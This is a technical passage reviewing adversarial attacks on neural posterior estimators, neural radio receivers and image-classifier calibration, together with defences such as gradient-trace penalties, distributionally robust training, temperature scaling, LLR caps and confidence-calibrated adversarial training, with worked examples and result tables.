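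$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[gg^{\top}\big].$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information with respect to the input. To this approximation, an attacker with a budget $\varepsilon$ maximizes the divergence by moving the input along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, which gives a divergence of $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\varepsilon^2$.

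The formula is exact for a Gaussian posterior whose standard deviation $s$ is fixed and whose mean depends linearly on the input. When a perturbation moves the mean by $\Delta$, the divergence is $\Delta^2/2s^2$. A shift of 0.3 is 0.3 standard deviations if $s=1$ and three if $s=0.1$, so the divergence is 0.045 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. If the posterior was calibrated before the perturbation, its 95% interval still contains the true value 94% of the time when $s=1$, but only 15% of the time when $s=0.1$.

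Exact posteriors are also sensitive to small changes of input. Sprungk's upper bounds on this sensitivity loosen as the posterior becomes more concentrated, which shows only that concentrated posteriors can be more sensitive. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (Cvetković and Lie, 2025) adds lower bounds, which show that in general they are. Precise measurements concentrate the posterior, so they make even exact inference sensitive, and a network that matched the exact posterior would be just as sensitive.

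### Attacks on neural posterior estimation

The founding study of such attacks on NPE is by Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*. Their attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta\mid y)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid y+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

with 200 steps of projected gradient descent, estimating the divergence at each step from five posterior samples. The attacker needs the network but not the true parameters, whereas the attack by Saini and colleagues on neural receivers uses the transmitted bits.

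Gloeckler and colleagues chose six tasks with fairly high-dimensional data, to give the attacker more dimensions to perturb. For each task, they used 100,000 simulations to train a normalising flow, a network that reshapes a Gaussian into a flexible density. They attacked 10,000 new observations at six budgets, from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. The table compares the largest budget with the typical length of the noise that the simulator adds to an observation, calculated from their settings.

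| Task | Parameters | Values per observation | Length of noise | Largest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian model | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Predator and prey populations | 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Images of digits from a VAE decoder | 3 | 784 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Voltage of a neuron (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 7 | 200 | 1.4 | 36.5 |
| Epidemic over time (SIR) | 2 | 50 | Depends on infections | 0.6 |
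| Epidemic on a grid (spatial SIR) | 2 | 900 | Depends on infections | 0.45 |

The perturbation sizes are hard to compare across tasks. For the digits, the largest perturbation is about a third as long as the noise vector, but noise alone would have to be ten standard deviations from its mean to move the input as far in that direction. For the neuron, even the smallest perturbation, with a length of 1.8, is longer than the noise vector. It may be invisible in a plot of the voltage, but a test of whether the data fit the noise model could detect it.

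In every task, the attack changed the posterior more than a random perturbation of the same length did, by several orders of magnitude in all but the linear Gaussian task. The local measure suggests why that task is different. For $n$ input values, a random direction gives an average divergence of $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/n$, where $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $F$. The worst direction gives a divergence $n\lambda_{\max}/\mathrm{tr}(F)$ times as large, a ratio between 1 and $n$. In the linear Gaussian task, $n$ is only 10 and most eigenvalues of the exact posterior's $F$ are close to 100, so almost any direction is about as harmful as the worst.

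As the allowed adversarial perturbation grew, the networks became overconfident around wrong parameter values, and their credible regions contained the true parameters far less often than they should have. Random perturbations reduced this coverage much less.

The results were similar for five kinds of density model, from a Gaussian with independent parameters to two kinds of normalising flow, so the model's flexibility wasn't the cause. Reversing the direction of the divergence in the attacker's objective also made little difference. An attack that lowered the probability of the true parameters badly damaged coverage, as expected, but it requires the attacker to know those parameters.

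### Did the network fail, or did the exact posterior move?

Even the exact posterior can move far under a small perturbation, so a large divergence between the clean and attacked posteriors doesn't by itself show approximation error. In the linear Gaussian task, the exact posterior's largest eigenvalue is about 100, so the largest perturbation, of size 2.13, can move it by $\tfrac12\times100\times2.13^2\approx227$ nats. Networks trained on 100,000 simulations mostly came close to this limit, but those trained on 1,000 could be far more sensitive, which is a clear sign of approximation error.

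For the other tasks, Gloeckler and colleagues drew parameters from the attacked posterior and ran the simulator with them. The resulting predictive samples matched neither the perturbed observation nor the clean one. They should have resembled the perturbed observation if the network had correctly accounted for the perturbation. In one example, the clean and perturbed voltage recordings each contain a single spike, but the attacked posterior predicts two.

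This evidence has a gap, because there may be no parameter value that can reproduce a perturbed observation. Predictive samples from the exact posterior would then fail to match it too. Gloeckler and colleagues found signs of this in the SIR task, where an attack made infections rise again after they had nearly reached zero. The simulator can't produce such a rise, and its noise is too small at low counts to explain one.

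In the same study, attacks on different networks trained for the same simulator largely differed, as did the observations that were easiest to attack, though similar networks shared some weak spots. If the attacks had exploited only the simulator's exact posterior, they should have been much the same for every network. Some vulnerable observations came from parameter regions with plenty of training data, so a shortage of nearby simulations can't be the whole explanation.

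In the most direct test, Gloeckler and colleagues compared the networks' posteriors with the exact posteriors on 100 pairs of clean and attacked observations per task. They used the known formula for the exact posterior in the linear Gaussian task and approximated it in three other tasks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method that uses the likelihood and not the network. The networks agreed fairly well with the exact posteriors on clean data and much less well on attacked data.

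For the digits, the exact posterior hardly moved while the network's posterior moved a long way, probably because the decoder's images form a three-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixels. A perturbation at right angles to that surface changes the distance to all nearby images by about the same amount, so it carries almost no information about the parameters. The predator-prey task gave a similar result. In the SIR task, strong attacks moved the exact posterior substantially, but the network's posterior often moved to a different place. Both causes of confident error can therefore be present in the same attack.

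MCMC is too slow to run on thousands of observations, but importance sampling, which reweights the network's own samples by the likelihood, can be a faster check.

### A neural circuit with 31 parameters

Gloeckler and colleagues also attacked a model that neuroscientists use in research. It describes the pyloric network, a small circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis*, as three neurons connected by seven synapses. The model has 31 parameters, one for each synapse and eight for each neuron's conductances, which control the flow of ions through its membrane.

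The study ran eight million simulations and kept the 750,000 that looked biologically plausible. Earlier studies had given the network hand-made summaries of the voltage traces, but this one used the traces themselves, with 800 values for each neuron. On clean data, simulations from the network's posterior closely matched the recording. After an attack, they no longer matched it, and the posterior was overconfident. Experts sometimes design summaries to withstand particular disturbances, so part of this vulnerability may come from using the raw data.

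### Training with a penalty on sensitivity

The local measure suggests a defence, which is to penalise $\lambda_{\max}$ during training. Computing an eigenvalue for every training example is expensive, so Gloeckler and colleagues penalise the trace of $F$. The trace is never smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$, and it is simply the average squared length of the gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_w(\theta\mid y)+\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(F)\big],\qquad \mathrm{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{q_w}\big\|\nabla_y\log q_w(\theta\mid y)\big\|^2 .$$

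At each training step, the algorithm computes the ordinary NPE loss on a batch of simulations. It then draws a few parameter samples from the network's posterior for each observation, five in the benchmark tasks, and averages the squared gradients to estimate the trace. It differentiates this estimate with respect to the weights, smooths the result with a moving average over training steps, and adds it with weight $\beta$ to the gradient of the NPE loss. On the digits, with a simple Gaussian posterior, this took under two minutes, while using the exact largest eigenvalue took five hours. Both gave similar robustness at small $\beta$.

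Two established defences from image classification served as comparisons. Adversarial training replaces each training input with the worst version that an attack can find within a budget. TRADES keeps the clean input but penalises divergence between the posteriors for the clean and attacked versions. Both run an attack for every example throughout training. The table gives average training times for a normalising flow with 100,000 simulations.

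| Training method | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary NPE | 60 s |
| Penalty on the trace of $F$ | 250 s |
| Adversarial training | 770 s |
| TRADES | 2,790 s |

All three defences made the posteriors much harder to move, and the trace penalty did about as well as the others. It also made the credible regions conservative, so that even under medium to strong attacks they often contained the true parameters more frequently than claimed. For the crab circuit, the posteriors for clean and attacked data became similar, and simulations from them matched the recordings again.

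A one-parameter example shows where the caution comes from. Suppose $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and the data are $y=\theta+\text{noise}$, with a noise variance of 0.01. The network outputs a Gaussian with mean $ay$ and variance $v$, so $\mathrm{tr}(F)=a^2/v$. With unlimited data, the penalised loss is lowest at

$$a=\frac{1}{1.01+2\beta},\qquad v=1-a .$$

The attacker then shifts $y$ by 0.3.

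| | No penalty | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of $F$ | 99 | 32 |
| Stated standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Actual error on clean data (standard deviation) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, clean data | 95% | 99.9% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, attacked data | 15% | 67% |

The attack moves the mean by 0.30 without the penalty and by 0.29 with it. In this example, nearly all the protection comes from widening the posterior, which makes the intervals much too wide on clean data. As $\beta$ grows, $a$ goes to 0 and $v$ to 1, so the network returns the prior for every input, which no attack can change but which is useless as an estimate.

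The trade-off between robustness and accuracy is better for high-dimensional data. A network may respond to features of the input that carry no information about the parameters, and the penalty can remove that response with little loss of accuracy. This fits the benchmark results, in which moderate values of $\beta$ greatly improved robustness and slightly reduced accuracy on clean data. Gloeckler and colleagues infer that many networks fit the simulations about equally well but differ in robustness. Beyond a certain $\beta$, accuracy fell quickly while robustness improved only slowly. In the comparison with MCMC, approximations on clean data were also worse with the penalty.

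Choosing $\beta$ takes some trial and error. Gloeckler and colleagues picked it by hand for each task, with values from 0.001 to 100. In their appendix, they conclude that the extra variance vanishes as the number of simulations grows, but there they sum the NPE loss over all examples and average the penalty, so the penalty's relative weight shrinks. Their algorithm averages the NPE loss too, so the extra variance remains however many simulations are used.

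Ensembling and noise augmentation, which take less computation, barely helped. The ensemble averaged the posteriors of ten networks trained from different starting weights. Noise augmentation added random perturbations to the training data, but these rarely point in the direction an attacker would choose, so training on them leaves the network almost as sensitive in that direction as before.

Adversarial training, by contrast, trains the network on inputs perturbed in the harmful direction. Gloeckler and colleagues show that the network then approximates the posterior for a simulator that includes the attack, rather than the posterior for the original simulator. The designer therefore again has to guess the attacker's method and how large a perturbation the attacker can make.

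### What followed

Later work on robust amortised inference often addresses accidental errors in the data rather than optimised attacks. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) added outliers to the data for a model of decision times. Networks trained on clean simulations were highly sensitive to the outliers, and training on contaminated simulations helped. Contamination of a known kind is easier to imitate in training than an attack designed against the finished network.

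*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) uses a self-consistency loss to avoid the drop in accuracy that comes with the trace penalty. By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the exact posterior, has the same value for every $\theta$. The loss puts the network's posterior in place of the exact one and penalises variation in this ratio. It needs no true parameters, so it can be computed on real observations. Training with it can correct the network on data similar to the unlabelled observations, but an attacker can look for inputs outside that range.

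Other methods target outliers. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) presents one such method, and Khoo and colleagues adjust the data summaries given to an already trained network.

### Confident bits and the limits of a local measure

Gloeckler and colleagues tested only continuous parameters, and their penalty may work less well for a neural receiver. For a bit with probability $p$ of being 1 and log-likelihood ratio $L(y)$,

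$$\mathrm{tr}(F)=p(1-p)\,\|\nabla_y L\|^2 .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the receiver is confident. For symbols of $\pm1$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the receiver's LLR is $L=20y$. The trace is 100 at $y=0$ but only 0.018 at $y=0.5$, where $L=10$. The local formula gives a divergence of 0.009 for an attack that moves $y$ from 0.5 to $-0.5$. The actual divergence is about 10, because the receiver goes from near certainty of a 1 to near certainty of a 0.

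When the signal is strong, most bits are confident, so a penalty on $\mathrm{tr}(F)$ over clean signals would do little to reduce the slope of their LLRs. The small gradient resembles the gradient masking that makes the obvious attack on a receiver fail. Penalising $\|\nabla_y L\|^2$ directly would avoid this problem, but it would also reduce slopes that the data justify.

If the LLR never changes by more than $K$ per unit of perturbation length, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can't reverse any bit whose LLR exceeds $K\varepsilon$ in magnitude. Dividing every LLR by a constant doesn't improve this guarantee, because it reduces $K$ and the LLRs by the same factor.

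A guarantee for each separate bit is unrealistic for a whole grid. In Saini and colleagues' simulation, the attacker has a perturbation budget of about 6 at a PSR of $-20$ dB. Concentrating that budget on a single symbol of size 1 would reverse the symbol's bits in any receiver, including an exact one. A useful guarantee would have to limit how many bits an attacker can reverse at once.

### Guarantees for conditional generative models

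*Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023) bounds the error, at a single observation, of a network that turns random numbers into posterior samples. The proof uses the Lipschitz property, which means that a function's slope is limited. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

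Training controls only the average error over simulated data. Suppose that average is at most $\eta$, and that simulated data have density $\alpha$ at the observation $y$. If the density changes smoothly, a small ball of radius $r$ around $y$ has a probability of at least $\tfrac12\alpha V_n r^n$, where $V_n$ is the volume of a unit ball in $n$ dimensions. Some point in the ball must then have an error no larger than $\eta$ divided by that probability, or the average would exceed $\eta$. If the network's posterior moves by at most $M$ per unit of input and the exact posterior by at most $C$, the error at $y$ itself obeys

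$$W_1\le (M+C)\,r+\frac{2\eta}{\alpha V_n r^n}.$$

For an attack of length at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between the exact posterior for the clean data and the network's posterior for the attacked data is at most $C\varepsilon$ plus this bound at the attacked input. As training improves with $M$ held fixed, the sum approaches $C\varepsilon$, the most the exact posterior could move, and the attacker would then gain nothing from the network's approximation.

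The bound is very loose in practice. With the best choice of $r$, it shrinks in proportion to $\eta^{1/(n+1)}$. For the 50 values in the SIR task, halving the bound would require dividing the average training error by $2^{51}$, or about two quadrillion. The bound also has the density $\alpha$ in its denominator, and an attacker can make $\alpha$ very small by choosing inputs that the simulator almost never produces. Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case bound isn't always practical and that it generally can't ensure a good approximation for such inputs.

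Wasserstein distance also doesn't measure confidence. Shifting a Gaussian by 0.3 gives $W_1=0.3$ whether its standard deviation is 1 or 0.1, although the narrow posterior loses far more coverage. A bound on how far a posterior moves is therefore reassuring only if the posterior is wide compared with that bound.

### Training against a worst-case distribution

DRO-NPE, the method of Laplante and colleagues for scarce simulations, also ends up penalising a gradient. Its worst case ranges over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance $R$ of the training sample. The exact worst-case loss is expensive to compute, so they minimise an approximate upper bound:

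$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_w(\theta_i\mid y_i)+R\,\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_{(y,\theta)}\log q_w(\theta_i\mid y_i)\big\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If the network's posterior were exact, the part of the squared gradient taken with respect to $y$ would average to the trace of $F$. The part taken with respect to $\theta$ directly discourages narrow posteriors, since its average is $1/s^2$ for a Gaussian of standard deviation $s$.

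Laplante and colleagues prove that, for a large enough radius $R$, the exact worst-case loss is very likely to be at least as large as the loss on unlimited simulations. The radius their theory gives is far too cautious for practical use, so they choose $R$ by measuring calibration on held-out simulations. On the predator-prey model, increasing $R$ steadily narrowed the gap between training and test loss, but beyond $R = 0.14$ the test loss rose because the posteriors had become too wide.

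DRO-NPE was tested against ordinary NPE and two other cautious methods on four benchmark tasks. It gave cautious or nearly exact coverage almost everywhere, though it remained slightly overconfident on the predator-prey model with 1,024 simulations. When the methods were used to estimate two cosmological parameters from 900 training simulations, ordinary NPE was severely overconfident and DRO-NPE came closest to correct coverage. Training DRO-NPE took about 1.25 times as long as training ordinary NPE on a GPU, and twice as long on a CPU. Searching for $R$ adds much more time. One run took 93 seconds with $R$ fixed and 1,521 seconds with the search.

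In principle, the exact objective would limit the average loss on the training simulations under any attack that moves each observation by at most $R$, because such an attack produces a distribution within the allowed distance. But the approximation drops terms of order $R^2$ and, like the trace of $F$, relies on gradients at clean data, which can be small even where a larger perturbation does great harm. The search also chooses $R$ to suit clean simulations, not to match an attacker's budget. Laplante and colleagues leave robustness to data outside the training distribution for future work and report no tests against optimised perturbations.

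## Recalibrating the stated probabilities

The trace penalty and DRO-NPE require training a new network. Recalibration takes less compute because it keeps the trained network and corrects only its output probabilities. This often works well on ordinary data.

### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling, the best-known method, has a single adjustable number. An engineer runs the network on labelled signals that were not in its training data and finds the temperature $T$ that minimises the cross-entropy loss of the rescaled LLRs:

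$$\min_{T>0}\ \sum_j \log\!\big(1+e^{-s_jL_j/T}\big),$$

where $s_j$ is again $+1$ for a 1 and $-1$ for a 0. From then on, the receiver divides every LLR by $T$. A temperature above 1 lowers all confidences, and one below 1 raises them. If there are more than two classes, the method divides the network's score for each class by $T$ before converting the scores to probabilities.

This correction is exact if every LLR is wrong by the same factor. For example, $T=2$ repairs every LLR of a receiver that assumes half the true noise variance. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the correction also reduced the ECE of image classifiers, from 2.5% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10 photographs and from 6.1% to 4.3% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 photographs degraded by blur, noise and similar faults, the ECE fell only from 18.2% to 14.0%.

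Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong bit. Since $T$ is positive, $L/T$ always has the same sign as $L$, so the decision stays the same and the stated probability of the wrong value stays above 50%. At $T=2$, a wrong bit's LLR of $-10$ becomes $-5$, which still gives the wrong value a probability of 99.3%. At $T=10$ that probability falls to 73%, but the stated probability of a correct bit with an LLR of $+3$ also falls, from 95% to 57%. Elnashar's result about bounded corrections leaves open that a larger correction could help, but raising the temperature further still wouldn't change the decision.

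### Three copies of one bit

Confidence matters as well as the bit decision, because the receiver combines LLRs. Suppose a transmitter sends a 1 three times and an attacker disturbs the first copy, so that the receiver outputs LLRs of $-10$, $+3$ and $+3$. Their sum is $-4$, which gives the wrong value a probability of 98.2%. Dividing each LLR by a temperature $T > 0$ changes the sum to $-4/T$, which is still negative, so the receiver still decides on the wrong value.

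Capping the size of each LLR at 3 makes the sum $-3+3+3=+3$, so the receiver gives the correct value a probability of 95.3%. Any cap below 6 would correct the decision here. The cap works because it lowers the confidence of the wrong copy and leaves the other two unchanged, while a temperature lowers all three by the same factor.

The same limit applies to some LDPC decoders. A decoder that picks the most probable codeword chooses the one with the largest total LLR over the positions where the codeword has a 1. Dividing every LLR by $T$ scales all these totals equally, so the choice doesn't change. The common min-sum decoder, which replaces the tanh formula for parity checks with the smallest of the incoming LLR magnitudes, is unaffected for the same reason. Temperature can change the result of a decoder that uses the full tanh formula, but it still can't single out the wrong bits.

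Lowering confidence only in the wrong bits could help a great deal. The decoder effectively treats a bit with an LLR near zero as missing, or erased. The code in Saini and colleagues' simulation sends two coded bits per information bit. At that rate, an ideal code can recover from random erasures of up to half the coded bits, but from random reversals of only about 11% if the decoder has no information about which bits are wrong. However, the wrong bits are hard to find. A cap relies on the size of the LLR, while averaging over several networks lowers confidence where the networks disagree.

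### What a cap costs

To see how many errors a cap adds on clean signals, suppose each copy of the symbol $+1$ receives independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.5, so that the exact LLR is $4y$. The table shows how often the receiver gets the bit wrong after adding the LLRs of three copies.

| Signal | No cap | Cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| One copy forced to an LLR of −10 | 69% | 18% |
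| One copy forced to an LLR of −20 | 99.9% | 18% |

Without an attack, the cap degrades performance about as much as a 0.3 dB loss of signal power. It also makes the individual LLRs underconfident. Copies that reach the cap have a stated probability of 95% but are right 99% of the time. But the cap limits the damage a single copy can do, however extreme its value.

The cap gives no such protection if the attacker spreads the disturbance across the copies. Moving one typical copy from $+1$ to $-2.5$, where its LLR is $-10$, takes 12.25 times the power of a symbol. Shifting all three copies by $-1.5$ takes only 6.75 times that power and leaves each with a typical LLR of $-2$. The magnitudes of these LLRs are below the cap, so their sum is $-6$ with or without it. A cap therefore works better against impulsive noise, or an attack that pushes a few bits far into the wrong region, than against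 an attacker who can disturb many bits moderately.

### Fitting the correction to clean signals

In this example, the LLRs are exact for clean signals. Fitting a temperature to enough clean signals would therefore give $T=1$, and choosing a cap by its error rate on them would lead to no cap. Both results would be the same whether or not an attack followed, because clean signals contain no information about which inputs an attacker will choose.

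Fitting the temperature to attacked signals doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that under an attack every bit has an LLR of magnitude 10, but only 80% of the bits are correct. The best temperature is $10/\ln 4\approx7.2$, which gives every bit a confidence of 80%. The receiver is then perfectly calibrated under this attack, but it makes the same wrong decisions, and it is severely underconfident once the attack stops.

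### Attacks on confidence alone

An attacker can also ruin calibration without changing any decision. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studied four versions of this attack on image classifiers. The underconfidence attack narrows the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 100%. The maximum miscalibration attack uses the true labels to lower confidence on correctly classified images and raise it on misclassified ones. The fourth attack shifts the confidence on each image to a randomly chosen level. All four discard any change that would alter the predicted class.

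The maximum miscalibration attack has a simple upper limit. If a classifier with $K$ classes has accuracy $q$, the attacker can at most lower correct predictions to a confidence of $1/K$ and raise wrong ones to 100%. The calibration error is then

$$q\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)+(1-q)=1-\frac qK .$$

Obadinma and colleagues attacked two networks on CIFAR-100, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) with 88.1% accuracy and a vision transformer (ViT) with 93.5%. They used Square Attack, which tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, so the attacker needs only the network's outputs.

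| Attack | ResNet-50 ECE | ResNet-50 mean confidence | ViT ECE | ViT mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% | 0.064 | 88.2% |
| Underconfidence | 0.540 | 46.5% | 0.572 | 40.4% |
| Overconfidence | 0.124 | 99.6% | 0.043 | 97.4% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% | 0.616 | 43.1% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% | 0.549 | 47.1% |

The overconfidence attack looks mild when judged by ECE because, if every prediction has 100% confidence, the ECE equals the error rate, which is small for an accurate network. The attack even improved the transformer's ECE, because the network had been underconfident on average, but it also raised the confidence of the transformer's wrong answers.

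Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 images that started near 90% confidence, lowering it to 78% took an average of 8.5 queries, while raising it to 99% took 36.5. Part of this difference arises because, in log odds, the increase is about two and a half times as large as the decrease.

These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on unusual image frequencies separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly, but did little better than chance on the overconfidence version. It still detected most overconfidence attacks that used the network's gradients.

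Although Obadinma and colleagues attacked only image classifiers, a similar attack could break a radio link without changing any bit decision before decoding. If three copies of a 1 have LLRs of $+8$, $+8$ and $-1$, they sum to $+15$, which correctly decodes to 1. If an attacker changes them to $+1$, $+1$ and $-3$, each LLR keeps its sign, but they sum to $-1$, which decodes to 0.

### Defences against calibration attacks

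The next table shows how several defences performed on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-100 under the maximum miscalibration attack.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 |
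| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling and splines (flexible curves fitted to the confidences) gave the best calibration on clean images and the worst under attack. Splines did much better under attack on two other image sets, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 to 0.13, but the ECE with temperature scaling was above 0.3 on both.

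The two most successful defences have weaknesses that the ECE doesn't show. Adversarial Attack on Attackers alters the network's outputs to mislead an attacker who searches by querying the network, but an attacker with the weights doesn't need those queries. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, maps low confidences to higher ones because an accurate classifier is usually right. This reverses most of the attack's effect on the ECE, since most images are correctly classified and the attack had lowered their confidence. But it doesn't reduce the confidence of wrong answers, and it raises their confidence where it was still low.

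A small perturbation can remove nearly all of a network's confidence in a correct answer. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a photograph of a Samoyed dog. The network still identified the breed after the perturbation, but its confidence fell from 40.1% to 2.3%. They propose adding such images to the training data, which addresses underconfidence rather than confident errors.

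### Bounds on calibration under attack

Testing a few attacks can't show that calibration will survive a stronger one. Emde, Pinto and colleagues therefore looked for bounds on the worst case in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024). They first showed that, for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255 raised the ECE from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted class. Adversarial training limited the rise, but the ECE started at 9.0% and reached 13.5% under attack.

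The bounds rely on randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and averages the network's predictions. Because the average changes slowly with the input, the method can guarantee with high statistical confidence that the predicted class stays the same within some radius $R$. It also gives a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on the confidence of the $n$-th prediction within that radius.

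From these limits one can bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between a prediction's confidence and its correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The worst case puts every right prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

$$\frac1N\Big[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Big].$$

A right prediction at 90% confidence normally adds 0.01 to the sum. If an attacker can lower the confidence to 70%, it adds 0.09.

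The ECE is harder to bound because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a single wide bin holds one right and one wrong prediction, and the attacker can set each confidence anywhere between 50% and 90%. The attacker maximizes the Brier score by setting the right prediction to 50% and the wrong one to 90%. The mean confidence is then 70% and the accuracy is 50%, a gap of 20 points. Setting both to 90% increases the gap to 40 points. With many bins, the attacker also chooses which bin each prediction falls into.

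Emde and colleagues estimate the worst-case calibration error by approximately solving an optimisation problem over confidences and bin assignments. Their solver found larger errors than two simpler methods did, but it may still miss the maximum, so its estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound.

They then fine-tuned networks on perturbations chosen to harm calibration. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the estimated worst-case ECE from 10.9% to 10.0% for perturbations of length 0.05, from 49.3% to 41.3% at length 0.5, and from 56.4% to 47.1% at length 1. A perturbation of length 0.5 changes a typical colour value by only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a worst-case error above 40% gives little assurance. On ImageNet, the improvement was only 1 to 2%.

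Both bounds also cover only predictions whose class provably can't change within the radius, so they exclude the errors that an attacker creates by changing the class. For CIFAR-10 at length 1, only 35 to 38% of images had a prediction that was both correct and certifiably stable.

### Softer labels for vulnerable inputs

One can train the network to be less confident where it is likely to be wrong, rather than correct its confidence afterwards. Qin and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changed each image's predicted class. They found that the images needing the smallest perturbations tended to have the most overconfident predictions, even without an attack. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the most vulnerable images were fairly well calibrated.

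Their method builds on label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to $1-\epsilon+\epsilon/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and divides the rest equally among the other classes. They sort the training images into ten groups by vulnerability and give each group its own $\epsilon$. After every pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy on validation images of similar vulnerability. If confidence exceeds accuracy, they lower the group's target in proportion to the difference.

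This reduced the ECE to 0.6% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.1% and 2.8% for ordinary label smoothing. The advantage was larger on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the ECE was 16.7% with ordinary training, 10.1% with label smoothing and 6.4% with the new method. But Qin and colleagues used attacks only to sort the images and didn't measure calibration under attack, so the improvement on corrupted images doesn't show that the network would become less confident on an input that an attacker had optimised.

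### Training for low confidence under attack

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training includes attacked inputs directly. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to be highly confident in the correct class throughout the allowed range of perturbations. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspected that this was why its protection often fails just outside that range. They instead train the network to become more uncertain as the perturbation grows, hoping it will remain uncertain beyond the range.

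Half of each training batch consists of clean images. For the other half, the algorithm searches for the perturbation $\delta$, with no pixel changed by more than $\varepsilon$, that gives the highest confidence in any wrong class. It then trains on a mixture of the correct label, with weight $\lambda$, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight $1-\lambda$, where

$$\lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\ \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{10}$$

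and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. With ten classes, the target for the correct class falls from 100% to 41% at a tenth of the allowed change, and to about 10% at half of it.

The trained classifier rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold, chosen so that it accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images. This threshold is not meant to guarantee coverage, unlike a conformal one. The table compares the method with ordinary adversarial training that uses the same threshold rule and the same mix of clean and attacked images. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. The attacked rows give the error rate among images that the attacker can get past the threshold, and the last row gives the error rate on clean images without rejection.

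| Perturbation | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, confidence-calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.03, as in training | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Total length up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| At most 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| None | 3.4% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.1% |

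Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the method generalised much better to unfamiliar types of attack and kept more accuracy on clean images. It did worse on CIFAR-10 against the attack used in training, and doubling the size of that attack defeated both methods. TRADES reached an error rate of 43.5% against the training attack on CIFAR-10, although its network had about ten times as many weights.

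Stutz and colleagues tested the defence unusually hard. They changed the attacks to maximise confidence in a wrong class and, for each image, kept the worst result from seven attacks with 84 starting points in total. On SVHN, the strongest single run produced an error rate of 23.6%, compared with 39.1% for all runs combined. This large gap suggests that gradients are a poor guide to this network's weaknesses, so a better search might find more of them.

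The method's name is somewhat misleading, because the method doesn't reliably improve calibration on clean images. When Qin and colleagues retested it with a larger network, its ECE was 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and 8.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.5% and 6.1% for ordinary training.

For a neural receiver, the equivalent of rejecting an image would be returning an LLR near zero. If the training generalised to radio signals, it would turn some confident errors into erasures, which a decoder handles much better. An attacker could still block the link by causing too many erasures.

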